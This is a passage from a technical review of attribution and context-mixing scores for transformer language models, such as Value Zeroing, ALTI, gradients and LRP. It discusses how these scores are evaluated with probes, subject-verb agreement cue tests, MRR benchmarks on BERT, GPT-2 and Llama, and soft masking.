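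They also found that agreement was lowest on easy sentences, where one might expect it to be highest. On SST-2, the average Pearson correlation was 0.24 for sentences the model classified correctly after every round of training, and 0.36 for sentences it got right only about half the time. They attribute this to the many words in an easy sentence that support the same answer. Small changes to any one of these words hardly affect the prediction, so gradients carry little information about which words the model used.

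The blank-out results fit this explanation, though only indirectly. Fine-tuning made BERT more accurate on the agreement sentences, but the correlation between gradient scores and blank-out rose, from 0.07 to 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.20 to 0.29 for DeepLIFT. These sentences are easy for the fine-tuned model, but each has only one cue word, so no other word could replace it.

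## Layer-by-layer tests on agreement sentences

The blank-out comparison needed one score per word for the whole model, so a layer score could do badly because of rollout. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also describes tests of each layer on its own. The researchers took 4,276 sentences from five BLiMP datasets on number agreement, each with an annotated cue word, and split them equally into training and test sets. They used BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with a different training procedure) and ELECTRA (which learns to detect replaced words), before and after fine-tuning on the task.

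### Cue alignment

Cue alignment measures how strongly a layer's scores for the target point to the cue word. Let C_j be 1 if token j belongs to the cue word and 0 otherwise, and let t be the target position. If the scores for t add up to one, the first version of the measure is a dot product:

alignment = Σ_j C_j · c_tj

This is the cue's share of the total score. The second version, average precision, uses only the tokens' ranking by score. For each cue token, it takes the proportion of cue tokens among all tokens ranked at or above it, then averages these proportions. For a cue word with a single token, the result is one divided by the word's rank.

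In an 11-token sentence, random scores would give a mean dot product of 0.09 and a mean average precision of 0.27. The two measures can conflict. A cue that scores 0.4 has a high dot product, but its average precision is only 0.5 if another token scores 0.5. If the cue scores 0.10 and every other token scores 0.09, average precision is perfect even though the scores barely distinguish the cue from the other tokens.

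Both versions also penalise scores that include the residual connection, because these scores give a large share to the target's own position and leave less for the cue. If the target ranks first, a one-token cue can come second at best, which limits its average precision to 0.5. Low alignment is then no evidence that the score ranks the other words wrongly. In BERT, the cue seems to stand out less once Attn-norm includes the residual connection and the first normalisation.

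For Value Zeroing and Attn-norm, alignment tends to be higher in later layers but rises unevenly. The norm-based scores that include more of the layer show no clear trend. The gradient scores, which use the derivative of the correct answer with respect to each layer's token vectors, give the cue the most weight near the original word vectors and progressively less in later layers.

Cue alignment alone cannot show which pattern is right. A score that put all its weight on the cue in every layer would have perfect alignment, even if information about grammatical number passed from the cue to the [MASK] position in only two layers.

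### The comparison with a number probe

The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's vectors, to find out where BERT's [MASK] vector gains information about grammatical number. Accuracy is a crude measure because a probe may reach 99% on two layers but need far more examples on one of them. They therefore used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors.

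The usual procedure trains the probe on a small block of examples, counts the bits it needs to encode the labels of the next block, adds that block to the training data and continues. The result is often expressed as compression:

compression = bits without the vectors / bits with the vectors

For 1,000 sentences, half of them singular, encoding the singular/plural labels takes 1,000 bits without the vectors. If encoding them with the probe takes 250 bits, compression is 1,000/250, or 4. In BERT, compression rose with depth and jumped at layers 4 and 9.

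The researchers then correlated compression with cue alignment across the layers. These are the results for pre-trained BERT, with ALTI and GlobEnc used without rollout.

| Score | Correlation with the probe |
|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 |
| Attn-norm | 0.52 |
| Attn-norm with residual and first normalisation | 0.12 |
| ALTI | −0.01 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 |
| Attn-norm with residual | −0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.86 |
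| Gradient×input | −0.96 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.97 |

Fine-tuning changed little. The correlation was then 0.64 for Value Zeroing, 0.56 for Attn-norm, −0.99 for gradient×input and −1.00 for DeepLIFT.

BERT has only 12 layers, so each correlation is computed from about a dozen points, however many sentences go into each point. If the layers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.12 to 0.89 for the correlation of 0.65, and about −0.58 to 0.57 for the correlation of −0.01. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so even these wide intervals are only a rough guide. The data therefore don't establish that Value Zeroing is better than Attn-norm, and at most suggest that it is better than ALTI and GlobEnc. The difference between Value Zeroing and the gradient scores is much too large to be noise.

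A more serious problem is that compression rises steadily with depth. Ranking the layers by compression therefore gives the same order as ranking them by number, so a score's rank correlation with the probe is just its rank correlation with depth. A score that gave the cue 0.01 in layer 1, 0.02 in layer 2 and so on would have a rank correlation of 1, whatever the sentence.

### What a gradient at a late layer measures

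*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes from the negative correlations that gradient scores are unreliable for individual layers. But unreliability doesn't explain a correlation of −0.96, because a score unrelated to what happens in the layers should have a correlation near zero. A simple explanation is that the gradient and the probe measure opposite parts of the same process.

Suppose a six-layer model moves information about the subject's grammatical number directly from the cue to the [MASK] position, a little in each layer. The residual connection copies the cue's vector unchanged, and the output depends linearly on how much of this information reaches [MASK]. The percentages below are invented.

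| Layer | Moves in this layer | Already at [MASK] | Still to come from the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 28 | 53 | 47 |
| 4 | 24 | 77 | 23 |
| 5 | 14 | 91 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 100 | 0 |

A context-mixing score should match the first column of percentages. The probe uses the [MASK] vector, so it follows the second column. Gradient×input, computed on each layer's output vector at the cue's position, equals the third column, because that position can affect the model's output only through what later layers take from it. The second and third columns always add up to 100, so their correlation is exactly −1. The first column has a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the probe.

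In this example, a perfect context-mixing score would get almost no credit on the probing test, and a perfect gradient score would get the worst possible result. The amount of information that moves in each layer is the increase in the probe's information, not its total, so even a good context-mixing score should not be expected to show a high positive correlation. Comparing the layer scores with the change in compression from one layer to the next would be more informative, particularly at the jumps in layers 4 and 9.

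BERT's architecture makes some of the fall in the gradient unavoidable. The model predicts the hidden word from the final [MASK] vector alone, so the derivative with respect to any other vector leaving the last layer is exactly zero. Before the first layer, the [MASK] vector contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, so the information about number has to come from other positions. Both facts hold for every sentence, however well the gradient describes the layers in between.

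Interventions on BERT suggest that the information really does move in this way. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, trained linear probes to find directions b_k that separate singular from plural subjects. They then changed a vector h to

h − α Σ_k λ_k b_k

where λ_k is the size of h along b_k. With α = 1 this erases the number, and with α of 2 or more it should reverse it. They obtained the strongest effects with eight directions and α = 5.

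In sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy", only the subject noun shows whether the subject is singular or plural. Reversing the number at the subject's position anywhere from the word vectors to layer 6 reduced BERT's accuracy to nearly zero, so the answer still depended on that position. In layers 10 to 12, changing the subject's vector had no effect. When Hao and Linzen instead found the directions at the verb's position and changed the vector there, accuracy fell to 7.6% at layer 12. The results were similar for 25 BERT models trained from different random initial weights.

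Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, reached much the same conclusion with sentences from Wikipedia. They erased number instead of reversing it, removing every direction from which a linear probe could read it. Erasing it at the subject reduced BERT's accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the masked verb did so only after layer 9. A gradient on the subject that faithfully measures the output's remaining dependence should therefore be large in early layers and small in late ones.

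The same experiments show that a probe can find information in a vector well before the prediction depends on that vector. Information about grammatical number at the masked verb grew over the first seven layers, by which point a linear probe could read nearly all of it. Yet erasing it there did not hurt the prediction until after layer 9, presumably because BERT could still take the number from elsewhere in the sentence.

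This doesn't prove that the gradients in the Value Zeroing experiments were faithful. The weight they give the cue might shrink with depth only because the weight on every word except the target does. Both explanations predict a correlation close to −1, so the published correlations can't distinguish between them. The correlations do support a narrower version of the paper's conclusion, that the gradient of the output doesn't show how much mixing happens in a particular layer.

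Sentences with a second cue could help decide between the two explanations. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular, and Hao and Linzen found that reversing the number at the subject alone had no effect in such sentences. If gradients reflect remaining dependence, they should give the subject less weight here than at the same layer in sentences without a second cue. If they only reflect depth, the two kinds of sentence should have similar curves.

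### Information that travels through other words

The six-layer example assumes that information about grammatical number goes straight from the cue to the target. In BERT, most of this information seems to take other routes. Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers. Blocking attention from the masked verb to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10 percentage points, while blocking attention from all tokens to the subject lowered accuracy by up to about 40. The first effect was close to its maximum when they blocked layers 6 to 10, and the second was largest when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Blocking a single layer had practically no effect in either case.

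When a word such as "of" carries the grammatical number of "pictures" to the target, a correct layer table credits "of", but cue alignment counts this as an error. Cue alignment therefore favours scores that emphasise direct transfer, and low alignment in a middle layer is only weak evidence against a score.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, compared Value Zeroing with a reference measure that involves the model's prediction. They had BERT and GPT-2 predict the last pronoun in Wikipedia biographies where two to six words, such as "Ron", "actor" and "he", reveal the person's gender. Based on Value Zeroing scores, BERT's target vector drew most on the first cue, starting in the middle layers, while GPT-2's drew most on the later cues. Replacing the names with "he" or "she" made no real difference, so the preference seems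 to depend on a cue's position rather than on whether it is a name.

For the reference, they ran a second version of each text with the gender of every cue reversed ("Amy", "actress", "she"). They then reran the original text with one token's value vector in one layer replaced by the vector from the reversed version, and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct pronoun. Value patching gave the same general pattern as Value Zeroing, except that when GPT-2 had only a first and a last name as cues, the first name mattered more. This makes sense because a surname rarely reveals gender.

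The agreement is evidence that what Value Zeroing measures in the representation also matters for the prediction. But the two methods are closely related, since both replace value vectors and leave the attention weights unchanged. With either method, a large effect at a late cue shows that GPT-2 uses that position, but the information there may have come from an earlier word. By the middle layers, the vector at "he" may already contain the gender of "Ron" and "actor", and the replacement vector comes from a text where all the cues have changed.

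For BERT, Attn-norm gave results consistent with Value Zeroing, while raw attention weights and attention rollout looked random. Attn-norm was also the closest to Value Zeroing in the probing results. Together, these results suggest that the choice between the two rarely matters for questions of this kind. Amirzadeh and colleagues had no version of Attn-norm for GPT-2.

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) compares trained and untrained speech models. It uses 1,000 French recordings with words such as "livre" and "livres", which sound the same, so the model has to infer the spelling from a cue such as "les". In XLSR-53, a trained 24-layer model, the cue contributed most in the middle layers, notably 10, 12 and 15. In the same model with random weights, the cue's contribution was low and uniform, so the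 pattern comes from training rather than the network's design. Running gradient scores on an untrained BERT would show how much of their decline with depth comes from the design alone.

The rise and fall in XLSR-53 also resembles the first column of the invented table more than it resembles probe results that keep rising. A similar pattern appears in a RoBERTa example from *value zeroing*, a note by the method's first author. For "Either you win the game or you [MASK] the game", the scores link matching words of the two halves in layers 4 to 7 and show hardly any mixing in the last layer, although a probe there could still find all the information that had already arrived.

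### Gradients that belong to one layer

Gradients can measure context mixing if they are derivatives of a token's vector instead of the model's answer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, called this hidden-token attribution. For an input token j and the vector y_i at position i in some layer, the score is

c_ij = ‖∂y_i/∂x_j‖ / Σ_k ‖∂y_i/∂x_k‖

where x_j is the original word vector. In BERT, a token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last.

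These percentages suggest far more mixing than the 18.8% per layer that Kobayashi and colleagues measured with norms. One reason is that hidden-token attribution covers all the mixing since the input, not just one layer's. Another is that it adds up the lengths of several dozen words' separate contributions, whereas the norm-based figure uses the length of their combined vector, in which opposite contributions cancel.

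The same formula works for a single step if x_j is the vector that enters the layer. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, applied it to the output of each attention head in BERT and compared the result with the attention weights. The Pearson correlation was above 0.85 for 90% of the heads. When they traced the gradients back to the input words instead, the patterns no longer matched.

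The high correlation is partly expected because, with fixed attention weights, the length of the gradient would be exactly proportional to the weight, much as in the earlier three-word example. The result mainly shows that a token's indirect effect on the attention weights is small. It also means that this version of the score shares the weakness of attention weights, since both ignore the length of the value vector.

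Modarressi and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the derivative by the token's vector before taking the norm. They used the result as the reference for their single-layer comparison on 256 sentences. This is a fairer test of a layer score than a gradient of the model's output, because the reference and the score describe the same step. Gradients can therefore be suitable for individual layers, depending on which output is differentiated.

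### How much depends on combining the layers

Modarressi and colleagues tested each layer score alone and after rollout up to that layer. In this comparison, GlobEnc's correlation with gradient×input rose from 0.41 to 0.77. The table gives the average rank correlations for BERT on SST-2.

| Layer score | Layer 6 alone | Layer 6, rollout | Layer 12 alone | Layer 12, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
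| Attn-norm | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Attn-norm with residual | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| GlobEnc | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Without rollout, the choice of layer score makes little difference. At layer 12 the three scores' correlations differ by 0.01, while rollout raises GlobEnc's by 0.36. Rollout helps much only if the tables include the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own vector. Plain Attn-norm's tables omit it, so multiplying them treats every layer as if it replaced the old vectors entirely, and rollout raises the correlation by only 0.04.

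The residual connection makes so little difference within one layer because it changes only the target's score for itself, so the other words keep their order. In rollout, that score determines how much information from earlier layers is kept at each position, which can reorder all the input words.

A correct table for layer 12 gives credit to positions that already hold mixtures of words, while gradient×input gives credit to the original words. The low correlations without rollout therefore don't show that the layer tables are wrong. The probing test had the reverse mismatch, because it compared gradients of the answer with information at a single layer.

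The rolled-out score that gave 0.77 had a correlation of about zero with blank-out on the agreement sentences, so the 0.77 isn't evidence that rollout combines the layers correctly either. Rollout can change a ranking more than the choice of layer score does, so a comparison of two layer scores should report results with and without rollout.

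## Whole-model tests on subject-verb agreement

Some scores explain the model's output directly, so we can compare them without deciding how to combine the layers. Arras and colleagues tested five of these scores in 2025 on about 29,000 sentences, using six models from the BERT, GPT-2 and Llama families. The ranking of the scores varied by model family. The gradient norm did about as well as any other score on the standard version of BERT, but on the smallest Llama 3.2 model it was barely better than random numbers.

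### The benchmark

The sentences come from Wikipedia and are less uniform than the BLiMP templates. Each has a present-tense verb and one to four attractors. A parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, finds the verb's subject, and the subject's tokens serve as the correct answer. BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked, while GPT-2 and Llama receive only the text before the verb. The models chose the correct verb form in 92% to 97% of the sentences, and Arras and colleagues evaluated the scores only on those.

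Each score explains the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) proposed this approach for language models. It reports that gradient×input for a single predicted word usually gives the highest score to the token just before that word. In an agreement sentence, that token is often an attractor.

In the pointing game, a score earns a point for a sentence if a subject token is among its top two tokens. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also takes the exact position into account:

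MRR = (1/N) Σ_s 1/r_s

where N is the number of sentences and r_s is the rank of the highest-ranked subject token in sentence s. Relevance mass is the subject's share of all the positive scores:

relevance mass = Σ_{j in subject} max(0, c_j) / Σ_j max(0, c_j)

Suppose the subject scores 0.6, the attractor −0.5 and two other words 0.7 and 0.2. These scores count as a hit in the pointing game and give a reciprocal rank of 0.5 and a relevance mass of 0.6/1.5, or 0.4.

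Arras and colleagues also tried a measure based only on signs, which requires a positive score for the subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Random scores get 0.50 on this measure, and gradient×input did best, at only 0.50 to 0.61 depending on the model. The gradient norm fails automatically because it is never negative. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption about signs was wrong. This makes sense because a word such as "these" can support the same verb form as the subject.

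### How the order changes with the model

The table gives the MRR for all six models. ALTI-Logit has no results for BERT, which it does not support.

| Score | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
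| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

Model size affects the ranking of the scores much less than model family does. GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL rank the scores in the same order, and in the other two families only neighbouring scores swap places. But AttnLRP ranks first on Llama and third on GPT-2, and the gradient norm drops from first on BERT-base to last on both Llama models. GPT-2 and Llama received nearly the same texts, about 11 tokens long on average, so the texts can't explain the difference between these two families.

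Each result is based on more than 26,000 sentences, so the sampling error is below 0.004. Even the gradient norm's lead of 0.013 over AttnLRP on BERT-base is therefore unlikely to be chance. It is still weak evidence that the gradient norm is better, because Arras and colleagues calculated two versions of the norm and reported only the better one, the gradient norm and AttnLRP tie in the pointing game at 0.775, and AttnLRP has the higher relevance mass (0.260 against 0.245).

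MRRs from different model families are not directly comparable, because the subject is more likely to rank high by chance in a short input. BERT's inputs are longer, averaging 30 tokens. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference in length to the different tokenizers and vocabularies, but a more obvious reason is that BERT also receives the words after the verb. Gradient×input's MRR of 0.316 on BERT-base is twice that of random scores, while its 0.353 on GPT-2 small is slightly worse than random.

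Even the best scores often rank a non-subject token first. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit has an MRR of 0.808 and a pointing-game result of 0.867, which together imply that it ranked a subject token first in 66% to 75% of the sentences. Its relevance mass is 0.342, so about two thirds of the total positive attribution went to non-subject tokens.

### Possible reasons

Arras and colleagues say they do not yet understand why the results differ so much between families, since most of the components are similar. Their results allow one fairly clean comparison, between AttnLRP and LRP, which differ mainly in that AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. This raises the MRR by 0.07 on BERT-base and by 0.28 on Llama-3.2-1B, but lowers it by 0.07 on GPT-2 small.

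There is independent evidence that the route through the attention weights matters in BERT. An ordinary gradient adds up all the paths from a word to the output. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) followed only the path with the largest gradient, again for the difference between the two verb forms. In the last layer's attention, 76% of this gradient for the subject ran through the keys. LRP and ALTI-Logit leave out the route through the attention weights.

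This fits AttnLRP's advantage over LRP on BERT. But a gradient measures sensitivity, so the subject's actual contribution could still come mostly through its value vectors. It also doesn't explain the GPT-2 result, which gets worse when the queries and keys are included. Either GPT-2 relies less on them to find the subject, or AttnLRP's rule describes its attention less well. Running the same path analysis on GPT-2 and Llama would help decide between these explanations.

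The marker that Llama adds at the start of a text may partly explain ALTI-Logit's weaker results on Llama-3.2-1B. In five example sentences for this model, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the marker, while AttnLRP focused more on the subject. If the marker pushed the subject from first to second place in 37% of all sentences, the MRR would fall by 0.185, the whole difference between GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B. But the marker is unlikely to be the only cause, because ALTI-Logit's pointing-game result also fell, from 0.867 to 0.690, and a subject in second place still counts as correct in that test. Ranking the tokens again without the marker would show how much of the difference remains.

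### The earlier ALTI-Logit evaluation

Ferrando and colleagues had already tested ALTI-Logit on sentences of this kind when they introduced it in 2023. They compared it with the gradient norm, signed gradient×input, and erasing single words. The table shows the MRR for GPT-2 small by number of attractors.

| Attractors | Average distance to the subject | ALTI-Logit | Gradient norm | Erasure | Gradient×input | Random scores |
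|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.641 | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.298 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 0.606 | 0.421 | 0.425 | 0.303 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 0.603 | 0.510 | 0.454 | 0.356 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 0.566 | 0.433 | 0.371 | 0.222 | 0.249 |

ALTI-Logit also did best on agreement sentences with larger GPT-2 models and with two other decoder-only families, OPT and BLOOM. But it did worse than the gradient norm on BLiMP's passive sentences, scoring 0.499 against 0.751.

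Ferrando and colleagues tested a simpler version that treats every vector as if it still belonged entirely to its own token, to see whether tracing mixed information back to the input words helped. With three attractors, the simpler version's MRR was 0.459, compared with 0.603 for the full method. The difference was smaller with one attractor (0.558 against 0.641). One would expect this if number information passes through other positions on its way from a distant subject.

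Arras and colleagues later found that Ferrando and colleagues had labelled the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even where it belonged to a different verb. In the invented sentence "The critic says that the actors in the film are famous", the first subject is "critic", but "are" agrees with "actors". A score that ranks "actors" first and "critic" second should get a reciprocal rank of 1, but the wrong label gives it 0.5. With correct labels, ALTI-Logit's MRR on GPT-2 small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60. The newer benchmark also filters its sentences differently, so the labels may not account for all of the increase.

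Wrong labels hurt a good score more than a bad one, because a score that ignores the subject does poorly even with correct labels. The mistake therefore made the scores look more alike than they were. With one attractor, ALTI-Logit's lead over the gradient norm grew from 0.21 in the old results to 0.26 on the corrected benchmark. The order of ALTI-Logit, the gradient norm and gradient×input on GPT-2 small stayed the same. ALTI-Logit also beats both gradient scores on the Llama models, so its lead over simple gradients holds in every decoder-only model that either group tested. Its position relative to LRP and AttnLRP depends on the model.

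Arras and colleagues did not retest erasure, but the labels are probably not the main reason for its low results. Erasure, a direct intervention on the input, also scored low on BLiMP sentences with a distracting noun and only one subject, where the labeling mistake could hardly occur. It reached 0.557, compared with 0.488 for random scores and 0.949 for ALTI-Logit, which alters neither the model nor the sentence. GPT-2 may be reacting to the ungrammatical fragments that erasure leaves, such as "A about the Impressionists".

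Ferrando and colleagues also compared correct with incorrect predictions on GPT-2 XL. According to ALTI-Logit, the cue word tended to add less to the difference between the two logits when the model chose the wrong form. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a high MRR because it connects the score to the model's prediction, not just to the sentence's grammar.

### Differences between gradient scores

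Whether a score uses gradients is a poor guide to how well it will do. On BERT-base, the gradient norm has the highest MRR in the benchmark and gradient×input the lowest, although both use the same derivative. They differ by 0.40, while the gradient norm and AttnLRP differ by only 0.01. The range is just as wide on Llama-3.2-1B if AttnLRP, a modified form of gradient×input, counts as a gradient score. The modification raises the MRR from 0.407 to 0.814. ALTI-Logit, which grew out of the norm-based scores, lies between the two at 0.623.

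A method's name is often not specific enough either. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) treated eight gradient scores as separate methods. The eight were the combinations of an ordinary or integrated gradient, a logit or probability as the output, and a length or dot product to reduce each token's vector to one number.

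The way each token's gradient×input vector is reduced to one number may explain part of the gap on BERT. The newer benchmark uses the signed version, the dot product, which sums the products of gradient and input. Suppose these products are 4 and −3.8 for the subject, and 0.3 and 0.2 for the word "of". The dot product ranks "of" first, with 0.5 against 0.2 for the subject, while the vector's length (its L2 norm) ranks the subject first, with about 5.5 against 0.4 for "of".

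The gradient norm takes the length of the gradient vector, whereas this version of gradient×input multiplies the gradient by the input vector and takes a signed sum. The masking tests that Ferrando and colleagues ran for ALTI suggest that the multiplication matters little. On verb-number sentences with BERT, the gradient norm had a comprehensiveness of 0.284, while gradient×input had 0.279 when they reduced it with a norm and 0.285 when they averaged the absolute values. This would make the signed sum the likelier source of the gap.

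A weakness of this argument is its use of a masking-test result to explain a cue test. Zaman and Belinkov found that the signed and unsigned versions of gradient×input had similar comprehensiveness but very different agreement across languages, so masking may be too insensitive to reveal the difference. The dot product also can't be the whole problem, because AttnLRP uses it too. Signs should even help on this benchmark, because every attractor has the wrong number and so should get a negative score and fall to the bottom of the ranking. An unsigned score may rank the attractor next to the subject. Running the norm version of gradient×input on the same sentences would show how much the reduction matters.

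Outside grammar, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* compared AttnLRP with a plain gradient score and with CP-LRP, a version of LRP that holds the attention weights constant. The test used 60 wrong answers from a language model. Changing the highest-ranked tokens corrected all 60 answers for both forms of LRP and 58 for the gradient. The gradient needed more changes, while AttnLRP and CP-LRP were almost equal. AttnLRP's large advantage over LRP on Llama's agreement sentences may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

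### What a known subject cannot settle

A cue test assumes that a faithful score ranks the subject first. This is reasonable on average for these models, because their accuracy is far above the 67% they would get by always choosing the plural. However, a faithful score can still fail the test on a particular sentence.

One reason is that a model may have a default answer. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split the output of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, into parts that came from particular words and parts that came from the network's biases. When they used only the biases to select a verb form, the result was correct for 98.8% of singular subjects followed by a plural attractor, and for none of the plural subjects followed by a singular attractor. Plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, while singular verbs depended on it only a little.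 The plural forms of these verbs were over five times as frequent in the training text, so the singular default did not simply reflect how common the forms were.

A faithful score for that network would often have ranked the subject low in singular sentences, which would have lowered its test result. A third of the sentences in the newer benchmark have a singular verb. Separate results for singular and plural subjects would show whether the transformers behave the same way.

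Attractors cause a similar problem. In an example from *diagNNose* (2020), a software library for analysing such models, a small version of RoBERTa chose the wrong verb form because the subject, "athletes", contributed too little to outweigh the negative contributions of other words. A score that highlighted only "athletes" would have hidden the reason for the mistake. Arras and colleagues left out wrong predictions, which removes the clearest such cases, but an attractor can also strongly influence a correct prediction.

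Poerner and colleagues added a second, looser criterion to handle wrong predictions. Under it, the top-ranked word may be any noun with the number the model predicted. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", "editor" meets this criterion even though "link" is the subject. They argued that an explanation should reflect what the model attends to, not what people attend to. The looser criterion fits that principle better, but it accepts a score that ranks the wrong noun first by accident.

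Words other than the subject noun, such as "A" in "A report about the Impressionists", can also show whether the subject is singular or plural. Ferrando and colleagues left out two groups of BLiMP sentences because words such as "many" gave the model a second cue, but natural sentences are harder to filter.

*Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues, 2021) tests English and Dutch recurrent networks without ranking the words. It compares the subject's scores for the verb form that agrees with it and the form that doesn't. This removes the competition with other words, but an unexpected result is still ambiguous. Some plural subjects received a higher score for the singular verb, which could be an error of the method or an accurate description of an odd model.

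An unfaithful score can also pass a cue test. A rule that always ranks the first noun highest would find the subject in many of these sentences without using the model. Attention to the subject can be misleading in the same way. Timkey and Linzen (2026) showed this in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* with four heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. At the verb, they forced the four heads to attend only to the wrong noun.

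The first measure is 1 if the model chooses between the two endings as it would with only the subject in the sentence, and 0 if it chooses as it would with only the other noun. The intervention lowered the average from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still favoured the subject. This drop was not reliably larger than the drop from the same intervention on four random heads. A second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, showed a somewhat larger effect for the four original heads than for the random ones. Information about the subject evidently reaches the prediction by other routes too. A score that relied on the attention of these heads would do well on a cue test but miss much of how the model arrives at its answer.

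### The missing Value Zeroing comparison

The benchmark does not include Value Zeroing, and no published study seems to have tested it on the same sentences. Arras and colleagues generally left out methods that need many runs of the model or a choice of baseline. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes Value Zeroing as computationally heavy. But that is a weak reason to exclude it here, because the inputs are short and the models are small.

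A fair comparison is harder to design than to run, because Value Zeroing scores have no sign and need rollout to cover the whole model. One solution would be to zero a word's value vectors in every layer and measure how the difference between the two logits changes. This score would have a sign and explain the same output as the other five, but it would no longer be the original Value Zeroing.

In the closest existing evidence, Amirzadeh and colleagues found broad agreement between Value Zeroing and value patching. They did not test gradients, LRP or ALTI-Logit, so their results can't show where Value Zeroing would rank in this benchmark.

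## Masking tests in current decoder-only models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan compared Value Zeroing with gradient scores on two larger decoder-only models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using masking instead of grammar as the test. The results for Value Zeroing depended heavily on the kind of masking. When they removed words outright in order of score, Value Zeroing had the best average on Llama. When they masked words at random, with probabilities based on the scores, it did about as well as random scores.

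### Soft masking

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests use only the order of the words. Soft masking also uses the sizes of the scores. It needs scores between 0 and 1 and treats each one as a probability. A word with score s_j keeps its vector with probability s_j, and otherwise zeros replace the vector:

x′_j = e_j · x_j, where e_j is 1 with probability s_j and 0 otherwise

The model then predicts the next token from the masked text. The Hellinger distance measures how far this prediction is from the original one, by comparing the two probabilities p_w and p′_w of every word w in the vocabulary:

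D = √(½ Σ_w (√p_w − √p′_w)²)

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To make different texts comparable, the test divides by D₀, the distance when every word vector is zero:

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_kept) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D_removed / D₀

Each word stays with probability s_j in D_kept and 1 − s_j in D_removed, so high-scoring words tend to disappear from D_removed. Higher values are better for both measures, whereas lower sufficiency was better in the ALTI experiments. Soft comprehensiveness can exceed 1 because a partly masked text sometimes changes the prediction more than an empty one.

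Unlike erasure, soft masking tests whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful. It is also meant to answer the objection that erasure leaves unnatural texts, but this difference is less clear because every softly masked text also has whole words missing.

### The retained-words bias

Because each score is also a probability, a method with higher scores overall keeps more words. Huang and Chan calculated the expected number of words kept in IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, before any correction.

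| Score | Words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Gradient×input | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method. Random scores beat every established method in the table, although they contain no information about the model. They average 0.5 and keep 80 words, so the reviews are about 160 words long. Value Zeroing therefore kept only about 5% of a review, which may be too little to preserve the prediction even if it chose the right words. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, so the number of words kept explains much of the methods' ranking.

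The same bias affects soft comprehensiveness. A method with higher scores removes more words there, which usually changes the prediction more.

### Equalising the number of words

The correction raises every score to a power α, so that the average probability equals a chosen target π:

(1/n) Σ_j s_j^α = π

where n is the number of words. A power below 1 increases the scores and a power above 1 reduces them, but neither changes their order. The following invented example uses a target of 0.4.

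| Word | Method A | A with α = 0.5 | Method B | B with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
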